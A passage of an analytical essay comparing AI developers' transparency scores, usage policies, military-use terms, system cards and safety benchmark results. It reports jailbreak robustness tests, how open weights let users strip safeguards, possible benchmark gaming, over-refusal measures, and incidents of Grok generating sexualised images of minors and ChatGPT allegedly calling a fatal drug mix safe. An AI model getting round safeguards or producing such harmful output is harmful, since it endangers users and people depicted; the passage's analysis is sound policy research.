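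The choice of companies is another problem. Wang and colleagues think that promises about model weights made little sense for the signatories that largely don't develop models, and even the six Forum members are an imperfect sample. Microsoft was scored on Phi-4, one of its own smaller models, although it also sells access to OpenAI's models. xAI and the Chinese developers never signed, so the scorecard leaves out some companies that might have widened the range of scores on both kinds of practice.

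### Disclosure over three years

Another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores each developer out of 100 on how much it discloses about building, testing and distributing its main model. The index has appeared three times, so it might show change over time. It also provides some direct evidence of how often developers get a zero for information they already have but haven't disclosed.

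| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Indicators | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers' own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | Reports from the developers |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Substantially revised | Developers' reports for 7, researchers' own search for 6 |

The first two editions sorted their indicators into three areas. Thirty-two upstream indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty-three covered the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safety measures. Thirty-five downstream indicators covered distribution, usage policies and effects on society. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average score rose by six or seven points in each area. Disclosure about how companies made their models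 therefore improved about as much as disclosure about the models and their use.

Part of the rise reflects a change in method. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, which could include information that had never been public. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this information accounted for about half of their points.

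Much of it concerned facts that the companies must already have known, such as the hardware they had used for training, and they published it once a group of academics asked. This is good evidence that zeros based on public documents understate what companies do, including in their internal processes. We can't infer from it how many of the White House zeros a similar request would remove, because a developer may be willing to say how many chips it used and still refuse to describe its defences against theft.

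The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated, but they also changed the indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that later editions would do this as the field changed. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score, 14.

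The new entrants can't account for the whole fall, because many established developers' scores fell too. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37. Harder questions could account for some of these declines, but not for cases in which a company stopped answering a question it had answered before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score in 2025 was among the highest.

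The 2024 and 2025 averages therefore don't measure the same thing. The 2023 and 2024 averages are based on the same questions, but the methods differed and so did some of the companies. The three figures are weak evidence that openness rose and then fell, and they can't show whether product practices spread faster than process practices.

In the 2025 results, Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models after release, and how that use affects the economy. The first two concern process, as the theory would suggest, but the other two concern the product once customers have it. Firms seem to withhold information about both process and product when it might help a rival or attract criticism.

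The Index also found that companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can inflate a score because a model may have seen the answers. Publishing evaluations is one of the practices that supposedly spread, and companies did converge on its form, but there is little evidence that they converged on its stringency.

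Firm strategy looks important. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78 points. Business customers may ask more questions before buying, but Wan and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on how much effort a company put into its report. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. Signing was voluntary, so the code may not have caused the difference.

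The five Forum members in the 2025 edition all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, public attention may move frontier developers towards similar levels of disclosure without getting any of them to disclose much more.

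## Usage policies and system cards compared as documents

A scorecard gives a company the same point for a short list of banned uses as for a long one, so it can't show whether usage policies became stricter. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the lists themselves, using the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Nineteen were American, three were Chinese (01.ai, Baidu and DeepSeek) and three were European (Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Stability AI in Britain). Klyman listed all 127 distinct uses that at least one policy banned, then marked which of them each developer had banned in nearly the same words.

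### What developers ban

All 30 policies ban content that breaks the law. Twenty-six explicitly ban misinformation or disinformation, and 26 ban harassment or abuse. Bans on privacy violations, discrimination and content that harms children each appear in 21 policies. Only nine developers restrict political content such as campaigning, eight restrict medical advice, seven ban weapons-related content and four ban content that promotes eating disorders.

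More policies mention misinformation than child sexual abuse material. Klyman suggests that this is because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be right, but developers also have less need to name child sexual abuse material, because the general ban on illegal content already covers it. Much misinformation is legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to say so.

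The table shows some of the longest and shortest lists, along with three of the rarer bans. "No" means only that the policy has no explicit ban.

| Developer | Country | Bans, out of 127 | Weapons | Political content | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 69 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | US | 46 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Canada | 46 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 44 | Yes | No | Yes |
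| Stability AI | UK | 44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | France | 38 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 01.ai | China | 11 | No | No | No |
| Together | US | 7 | No | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | 6 | No | No | No |

None of the 30 developers has all three of the rarer bans. A developer's home country is also a poor predictor of how many bans it lists, since American developers alone range from 7 to 69.

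Klyman also measured how far each pair of policies agreed, as the share of the 127 uses that both ban or that neither bans. This measure flatters short lists. Together and the Technology Innovation Institute have 13 bans between them, so they can disagree on at most 13 uses. Even if they had no ban in common, they would agree on

(127 − 13) ÷ 127 = 90%

of the list. The low scores are more informative. Anthropic's policy agrees with Cohere's on less than 60 per cent of the uses, so the two differ on at least 51. Anthropic has 23 more bans than Cohere, which accounts for only part of the difference. For the numbers to add up, Cohere must have at least 14 bans that Anthropic doesn't have in similar words. Some of these will be differences of phrasing, because Klyman counted a match only when the wording was nearly identical. Still, Cohere's policy is not simply a looser version of Anthropic's.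 The companies had converged in form and had not converged in stringency, and it's often unclear which of two policies is the stricter.

Some of the rules the policies share have more to do with business than with safety. Sixteen of the 30 developers forbid customers to build a competing service, and another six forbid them to train other models on the outputs. In total, 22 developers protect themselves from rivals, compared with seven that explicitly ban weapons content.

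How much a ban burdens the developer also seems to matter. Developers that release their model weights for anyone to download list 24.5 bans on average, versus 20 for those that keep their weights private. One reason Klyman offers is that developers often can't enforce a policy on people who run the model on their own computers, so an extra ban adds little burden. The gap is small relative to the variation within each group, and the averages exclude the many open developers with no policy.

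Klyman looked for developers that had a policy, so the fact that all 30 in his study have one is no evidence that the practice was universal. He gives seven examples of models released without one, including xAI's Grok-1, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL. Mistral is among the 30 because it had terms for its paid service, but its Mixtral-8x7B is also among the seven because Mistral released the weights under a licence with no limits on use.

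### The effect of law in China

The effect of law on the text of usage policies is clearest in the Chinese policies. Official guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power. Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users to generate content that endangers national security, leaks state secrets or damages the honour of the state, and Klyman traces these clauses directly to the guidance. The two policies are among the most similar in his sample. No comparable requirement existed elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, and the White House commitments asked companies to report inappropriate uses, but neither requires a company to ban any specific use.

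Klyman reports the state-security clauses only from the Chinese developers. China's strict rules about what a model may produce were effective where the law applied but seem to have had no influence elsewhere. A simple version of trading-up theory might predict that they would spread, because China is a large market. However, a usage policy is easy to vary by country, and a developer that doesn't sell in China has no reason to adopt Chinese terms anywhere.

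### Military use

Military use is a good test of whether policies became stricter or looser over time because several companies publicly changed their positions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. This is accurate for OpenAI and Meta but only partly accurate for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

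Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy included "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples of banned activity with a high risk of physical harm (The Intercept, 2024). OpenAI then removed "military and warfare" but kept a ban on weapons. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry for that day, but it mentions only clearer wording and more guidance for specific services.

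Meta bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" in the policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models. On 4 November 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, it made an exception for US government agencies, their defence contractors and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). In September 2025 it extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions.

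Google's AI Principles of 2018 had a section on applications it would not pursue, which covered weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the section on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. The removal was a real retreat, but it did not loosen a usage policy, because the pledge covered Google's own conduct and not the terms it set for customers. Google's usage policy was not among the seven in which Klyman found an explicit weapons ban in April 2024. The pledge also did not rule out all military work, since Google won a place on a Pentagon cloud computing contract in December 2022, while the pledge was in force.

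The Future of Life Institute quotes no earlier Anthropic ban on military use as such, and its dated entries for the company begin with a November 2024 partnership to supply American defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for governments by late June 2024. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity. The bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, has nearly the same terms and adds domestic surveillance to the uses that remain forbidden.

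Mistral may also belong on the list of reversals, although the Institute groups it with xAI as a company that was already seeking defence work when the others changed course. Mistral's policy was one of the seven with an explicit weapons ban in April 2024. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a maker of strike drones, to develop models for defence platforms. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". Mistral may have kept the ban for ordinary customers and written separate terms for armies, which is roughly what the American companies did.

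### Downward movement, and how much convergence

Between January and November 2024, two developers narrowed their general bans on military use and a third made exceptions for intelligence work. No law required these changes. Under the simple version of trading-up theory, product practices such as usage policies should have become stricter.

It is harder to say whether the companies also converged. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so by then all four were selling to the same buyer. The terms they offered differed. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use" and insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified networks.

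OpenAI also named three limits when it announced its deal: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It said several other frontier developers generally shared these limits. Google has said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. So three of the companies share something like a common minimum, which falls well short of a ban on military use. The wording still allows for considerable differences. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships do not rule out offensive operations or some uses in targeting, as long as people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

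The terms for ordinary customers loosened much less. The usage policy that OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026, to take effect on 20 November, bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. It also requires OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or police use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise forbids customers to design weapons or build targeting software, and it lists battlefield management among the banned forms of tracking. Both companies reserve the right to give governments different terms.

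This makes the published policy a poor guide to what a government customer may do. The Future of Life Institute cites press reports that Claude may have helped select targets in Iran, including a school where a strike killed many children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The public ban on targeting software doesn't establish whether such use was prohibited, since the contract could have changed the ban.

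### What the theory's defenders could reply

A defender of trading-up theory could point out that it predicts stricter rules only when an important market demands them. German carmakers built cleaner cars because California required them and the carmakers wanted to sell there. AI developers also wanted to sell to the Pentagon, but it insisted on fewer limits.

Events in 2026 provide good evidence for this. After Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign entities, and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. By May, OpenAI and several other companies had agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The evidence for 2024 is thinner. Klyman cites reporting that OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" to make partnerships with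 armed forces possible, but the large contracts came later, and a company might loosen its terms in the hope of attracting a buyer before any buyer asks it to.

The condition for selling one strict version everywhere is F > (c − p) × q. Here F, the cost of a second version, is little more than the cost of drafting a separate contract, and p, the premium for strictness, is negative if the buyer dislikes the limits. With F near zero and p below zero, the condition fails, so we should expect a strict version for the public and a looser one for the military. The models themselves can differ as well as the contracts. In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that, in its own words, "refuse less" when working with classified material.

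I find this a convincing defence of the mechanism, but it leaves little of the prediction intact. If product practices tighten only when the valued customers want them to and splitting the product is expensive, we can predict little about which way a practice will move from knowing that it is a product practice.

Public pressure sometimes pushed in the opposite direction. OpenAI soon amended its February 2026 military deal after critics complained of loopholes for surveillance, adding that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because the buyer was the same but public attention had grown, the change supports the visibility explanation, at least for a contract that was already in the news.

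A second reply is that military use is only one subject among many, and that policies on other subjects tightened. Some did. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic announced a new section on compromising computers, networks and infrastructure, because models that can act on their own had made such attacks easier to scale. OpenAI's changes of October 2026 clarify its protections for children and teenagers and its requirements for human review of high-stakes actions.

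Other changes loosened the policies or moved them in different directions. Anthropic was among the nine developers that restricted political content in April 2024. Its current policy's election section covers deception, voter suppression and the disruption of elections, but does not list campaigning or lobbying, both of which OpenAI still bans. In July 2024 Meta began to let customers use Llama's outputs to train other models, perhaps to gain market share, as Klyman suggests. OpenAI's October 2026 policy spells out at length that customers may not do this to build a substitute for its own models. The two companies moved in opposite directions on the same clause, each apparently for commercial reasons. These examples make a general tightening look unlikely, though repeating Klyman's count on the policies of late 2026 would be a better test.

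### When system cards appeared

A usage policy binds the customer, unlike a system card, which only provides information. A model card can list uses the developer did not intend, but Klyman notes that it is not an enforceable contract and that licences and terms of service generally don't refer to it.

By the end of 2023, the large American developers normally published some account of safety testing on the day they announced a flagship model. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, Anthropic for Claude 2, Meta for Llama 2 and Google for Gemini 1.0. The formats differed, with Meta and Google putting the material in long technical papers. Anthropic and Meta again published accounts at launch in 2024, with Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. In 2025 Anthropic published a system card with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI published one with GPT-5.

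There were notable exceptions, most of them in 2025.

| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | System card in August 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Technical report at release, with very little on safety testing; fuller safety results in September |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, as an experimental version | Short model card about three weeks later; longer report in June |
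| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No system card; the announcement covered performance and price |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later |

OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. This exposes a weakness in the White House commitments, which called for a report on each *significant* new release but let companies decide which releases were significant. Google could similarly point out that it had called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, though people were already using it.

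DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which account for half the table's rows, never signed those commitments. This is only weak evidence that the government's request mattered. Companies that already cared about publishing safety results were also more likely to sign, and the other three rows belong to OpenAI and Google, which signed.

The timing also bears on whether customers drove the practice. A buyer who relied on a system card to choose a model would want it before buying. Google and xAI released their best models without one and apparently didn't expect the delay to hurt them much. Large business customers may have received safety information privately, but then the public card was for others, such as researchers, journalists or regulators.

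### What the cards contain

The contents vary even more than the dates. OpenAI's GPT-4 report described removing some erotic content from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 card described tests of how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests. By contrast, the Grok-1 card gave the intended use in a single sentence about tasks such as answering questions and helping with code, and the Mixtral-8x7B card did not state an intended use. Klyman treats all of these as documentation published with a model, and they would carry equal weight in a simple count of model cards.

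By mid-2026 the largest gap was between the leading American developers and the rest. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of seven experts to grade nine companies on how thoroughly they had tested their current flagship models for severe risks, including whether outsiders had tested them. The panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
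| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

These grades measure more than the system cards, because the panel also saw research papers, policies and survey answers. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, and all four received a D− or an F. Some of them may test more than they publish, but the panel relied mainly on public documents, so detailed system cards gave it much more evidence. The identical grades at the top suggest that three developers had reached a similar standard. Mistral's F is hard to explain with any theory based on strict markets, since its home market has the most developed AI law of the three regions in the index.

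### Two readings of a system card

A system card can count as product information, like the label on a medicine, because the customer receives it with the model and it describes what the model can do, where it fails and what it is unsafe for. It can also be a report on how the company worked, covering what it removed from the training data, whom it asked to attack the model and who approved the release. Documenting these steps does not change how the model behaves.

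If system cards are product information, their spread among the large American developers fits trading-up theory. A defender of the theory then has to explain why some cards came late or not at all in 2025, when the practice should have been well established, and why the newer entrants' cards were so thin. If the cards are reports on the development process, the theory predicts these gaps, but the spread is a counterexample because most of the leading companies adopted a process practice before any law in their home markets required it. The same classification has to apply to the companies that published cards and those that didn't.

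Classifying each statement in a system card as about product or process is more promising than classifying the whole card. One rough test is whether a customer who has only the released model could check the statement. A customer can measure how often Claude 3 refuses harmless requests, so that part of its card is about the product. What OpenAI removed from GPT-4's training data counts as process, because nobody outside the company can check it.

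Tests for severe risks are hard to classify as either product or process information. Their results, such as a finding that a model can't help much with a biological weapon, seem to describe the product. But to find out what the model is capable of, developers often test a version that they have not trained to refuse and that customers never receive. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and how strongly to guard it, so they look more like a record of an internal safety check than a product label.

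Wang and colleagues found a gap between reports of capabilities and evaluations of severe risks. On this division, customers can check the capability reports but mostly can't check the risk evaluations. Trading-up theory predicts a gap in this direction, but so do explanations based on visibility and cost.

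## Content safeguards measured in deployed models

Two developers can ban the same use in the same words and still sell models that respond differently to requests for it, so we have to compare the models' answers to see whether content safeguards converged. Researchers do this with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests sent to many models and scored by the same rules.

### How a benchmark scores a refusal

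Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* from 16 company policies and 8 government regulations from the EU, the United States and China. They sorted the risks in these documents into 314 categories and wrote 5,694 requests to cover the categories. One request gives the model a fictional bank customer's income, debts and credit score and asks it to decide on a loan.

GPT-4o, a language model, grades every answer. An answer that helps with the request scores 0, even if it includes a warning. An ambiguous answer scores 0.5, and a refusal scores 1. The refusal rate is the percentage of answers that score 1. GPT-4o's grades agreed well with human grades, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

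Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, instead combined five existing tests and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 requests that almost anyone would call harmful.
- HarmBench covers harder cases, including chemical weapons and misinformation.
- AnthropicRedTeam uses conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful answers.
- XSTest also penalises excessive caution, so a model loses marks if it won't explain how to "kill" a stuck computer process.
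- BBQ has little to do with refusals. It uses multiple-choice questions to check whether a model relies on stereotypes.

Two language models grade every test except BBQ. Finding suitable graders took some work, because some models wouldn't grade harmful material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73 per cent of one batch of answers.

Regulators don't always want a high refusal rate. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude 3 models refused about 71 per cent of requests in the 11 categories they matched to the "high-risk" and "unacceptable" tiers of the EU's AI Act, and concluded that no model's refusals fully aligned with the Act. But the Act permits high-risk uses that meet its conditions, so a model that assesses a loan application isn't necessarily breaking it. Their benchmark also treats the model as the whole system, although a bank might have an employee check each decision.

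### Policies and behaviour in 2024

Refusal rates varied widely among the 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89 per cent of the requests, while DBRX Instruct, from the data company Databricks, refused 15 per cent.

Models often failed to follow their developers' policies. The Claude 3 models refused more than 90 per cent of requests in most categories in Anthropic's policy, but fewer than 20 per cent of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's models also refused few of these requests, and they were generally less strict about the risks in OpenAI's own policy, including political persuasion.

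OpenAI's safeguards also seem to have loosened for a time. Across four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released between March 2023 and January 2024, the average refusal rate in the categories covered by OpenAI's policies fell from above 60 per cent to below 40 per cent. The two newest versions refused fewer than 10 per cent of military requests. Zeng and colleagues connect this to OpenAI's removal of "military and warfare" from its policy, but one of those versions dates from November 2023, two months before the policy changed, so the new policy may have reflected how the model already behaved.

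### Whether the spread narrowed

The Future of Life Institute retrieved AIR-Bench scores for eight companies on 3 November 2025. It retrieved scores again on 31 May for its 2026 index and added Mistral.

| Developer | November 2025 | May 2026, as published | May 2026, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Alibaba | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
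| Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Meta | 0.71 | Not available | Not available |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.40 | 0.33 |

At least one published average for 2026 must be wrong, because Google DeepMind's 0.77 is below its scores in all four of the benchmark's broad risk areas, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. The averages published in November were simple means of the four areas, to within rounding, so the last column recalculates the averages in the same way.

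Among the seven companies with scores at both dates, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 53 points to 17 (16 with the recalculated figures). The average rose from 0.68 to 0.84, with nearly all of the rise coming from xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The companies' safeguards became stricter and more alike, as trading-up theory predicts for a product practice.

The improvement came late, however. The gap was still 53 points near the end of 2025, and including Mistral in 2026 brings it back to at least 54. Some of the improvement may also come from which models were tested. Z.ai's November score was for GLM-4.5-Air, which was not its flagship at the time. AIR-Bench's requests are also public, so a developer could train a model to refuse them without making it much safer in general. The scores contain no evidence that any developer did this, but they don't rule it out.

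### What high averages can hide

The companies look much more alike on HELM Safety. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report warns that the benchmark may no longer pick up meaningful differences, a risk Kaiyom and colleagues had noticed when they launched it.

In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.98 across the five HELM tests and xAI's Grok 4 averaged 0.84, a gap of 14 points. On HarmBench alone, they scored 0.98 and 0.40, a gap of 58 points. The gap in averages was much smaller because all six companies with HELM scores got at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests.

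The 2026 averages have a different problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ and Mistral Large scored 0.14, although guessing among three options would give about 0.33. BBQ accepts only exact matches, so these models may have answered in the wrong format. The Institute appears to have left the zero out of Gemini's average but kept the 0.14 in Mistral's. Without BBQ, Mistral's average would be 0.81 instead of 0.67.

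Stanford AIMS's catalogue pages *HarmBench* and *XSTest* mark those tests as saturated, which normally means that scores are too high to separate the leading models. This seems premature for HarmBench, since companies' scores in May 2026 still ranged from 0.47 to 0.99.

The next table shows scores on HarmBench and two harder tests from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Agent Red Teaming measures how vulnerable a model is to attack when it can take actions. The virology test uses expert questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone cause great harm. The Institute treats lower scores as better on both, so the virology figures are presumably the percentage of questions that a model failed to refuse. Each cell gives the late 2025 score, then the May 2026 score.

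| Developer | HarmBench (higher is better) | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) | Virology (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98, 0.99 | 54.0, 41.5 | 92.5, 84.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.92, 0.94 | 40.0, 44.5 | 31.5, 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.65, 0.87 | 90.6, 68.0 | 100, 99.5 |
| xAI | 0.40, 0.91 | 65.0, 90.1 | 55.0, 43.9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47, 0.68 | 90.1, 90.9 | 100, 100 |
| Z.ai | None, 0.80 | 83.4, 75.8 | 100, 98.4 |
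| Alibaba | None, 0.99 | 87.2, none | 100, 99.5 |
| Mistral | None, 0.47 | None, 90.9 | None, 100 |

The spread on Agent Red Teaming hardly narrowed, staying at about 50 points. On the virology questions, models from five of the eight companies refused almost nothing in 2026. xAI's results improved greatly on HarmBench but declined greatly under attack. HELM puts HarmBench's requests to the model directly, so xAI may have improved Grok's responses to plain requests without making it more robust to attack.

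Mistral's score on HELM's version of HarmBench hardly changed, from 0.45 for Mixtral 8x7B in 2024 to 0.47 for Mistral Large in 2026. The EU's AI law seems to have made little difference here, as with Mistral's risk assessments.

Other tests also find large differences under pressure. When Kaiyom and colleagues altered HarmBench requests to get round safeguards, the scores of nine models fell by about 26 per cent on average, with falls of 10 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stanford HAI reports that safety ratings on AILuminate, another benchmark, fell for nearly every system under deliberate attack. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) found average safety scores from 52.4 to 86.2 per cent among 20 commercial models. Contreras's company sells the testing platform, so it has an interest in finding problems, but the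 result is in line with the others.

Overall, developers have converged fairly well on refusing plainly harmful requests, but much less on withstanding a determined user. The cost and visibility explanations predict this difference, but trading-up theory doesn't explain it, because all of these safeguards are product practices. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software behind both HELM leaderboards entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which may make the trend harder to follow.

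### Grok's images and OpenAI's response to deaths

Benchmarks also miss much of what happens when people use a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for sending models single requests without considering how users and the surrounding service affect safety. For example, people can use xAI's Grok through a public account on the social network X, where many others see the results.

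Over one 24-hour period in January 2026, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X, according to a Bloomberg report that the Future of Life Institute cites. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 that depicted children.

The company first responded on 4 January by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On 15 January it said it had globally blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Guardian reported the next day that the separate Grok app could still make such images and that people could post them on X. In March, three teenagers filed a class action alleging that Grok's image generator had used photos of them to produce child sexual abuse material.

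A worldwide restriction is the kind of spread that trading-up theory describes. However, the company seems to have applied a stricter rule to its public account than to its app. This supports the visibility explanation, although the risk of legal action grew at the same time as the publicity and may have mattered as much.

OpenAI made broader changes after deaths linked to ChatGPT. A Texas couple sued the company in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had told their 19-year-old son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe, and that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would have ended such conversations. OpenAI replied that it had since replaced the version involved and added safeguards developed with clinicians. It told the Institute that it had begun running new mental health tests before releasing models, starting with GPT-5.3.

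A second case led OpenAI to make changes specific to Canada. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account eight months earlier but had not alerted the police, although some employees had reportedly recommended doing so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible and promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

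OpenAI described most of these changes itself while facing lawsuits and public criticism, so its account deserves some caution. Still, both companies tightened their safeguards only after the harm had become public, and neither needed to make these particular changes to sell in a strict market. OpenAI's response was broader than xAI's, which suggests that a firm's strategy also matters.

### Chinese rules and country-specific filters

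China is a useful test of whether companies use different product safeguards in different markets, because it has detailed rules about AI content. Providers must visibly label AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and must add standard metadata to the files. The government has acted against companies that didn't comply.

China's labelling rule for text has had little visible effect on developers elsewhere. The Institute found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. OpenAI developed a text watermark but didn't adopt it, partly because it might stigmatise non-native English speakers. Google marks text with a hidden pattern called SynthID, but China requires a visible label. The state-security clauses in Chinese usage policies have not spread to developers elsewhere either.

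Chinese developers that also serve foreign customers provide a better test. Suppose someone puts the same politically sensitive question to a developer's Chinese service, its foreign service and a downloaded copy of the same model. If all three refuse, the developer has probably trained the refusal into the model, so the Chinese rule also affects users abroad. If only the Chinese service refuses, the developer is probably using a filter only there.

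The benchmark results can't settle this, because they give one score for each model, not one for each country. They do offer a hint, because DeepSeek's R1 refused only about 48 per cent of AIR-Bench requests in November 2025, even though China's rules for generative AI services date from 2023. DeepSeek may have complied through filters on its Chinese service, which the benchmark didn't test. Many of the requests may also concern risks that matter less under Chinese law. The Institute's entries on labelling don't help either, because they credit the Chinese companies based on what the law requires and cite no tests of their output.

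### What open weights change

Every score above was measured on a model as the tester found it. If a developer releases the weights, users can change them and potentially disable all the model's built-in protections.

In November 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai released the weights of their best models without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to keep working after someone modifies a model. By mid-2026, Meta had kept the weights of its new flagship, Muse Spark, private, but DeepSeek and Z.ai still released theirs, as did Mistral. Z.ai had the highest AIR-Bench score in May 2026. Its model may refuse more requests than any other in the table, but this does little to stop someone willing to modify it.

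This weakens the comparison with cars. Each driver who removes a catalytic converter has to do it separately, and an inspector can find out, whereas one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified copy with everyone. A strict market can still influence the version the developer publishes, and most ordinary users will probably never change it. But convergence between developers' official versions doesn't mean the models people can obtain are equally safe.

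The same applies when companies keep their best models private, because OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba have all released the weights of less capable models. The risk from these releases depends on what the models can do, since a model with little knowledge of virology can't give much dangerous help even without refusals. As open models improve, the safeguards on the best private models will prevent less of the total harm. Even among services that keep their safeguards in place, a determined user can look for the weakest one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that the cost of reliably defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

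## Weight security and internal deployment in company policies and survey answers

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, just as anyone can with published weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that safeguards on deployed models work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. These product practices therefore depend on weight security, a process practice that customers can't see.

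Weight security had the lowest average on the White House scorecard, about 17 per cent, but that score measured disclosure at the end of 2024. Safety frameworks and survey answers show more of what companies have promised since then, though not whether the companies kept those promises.

### RAND's five security levels

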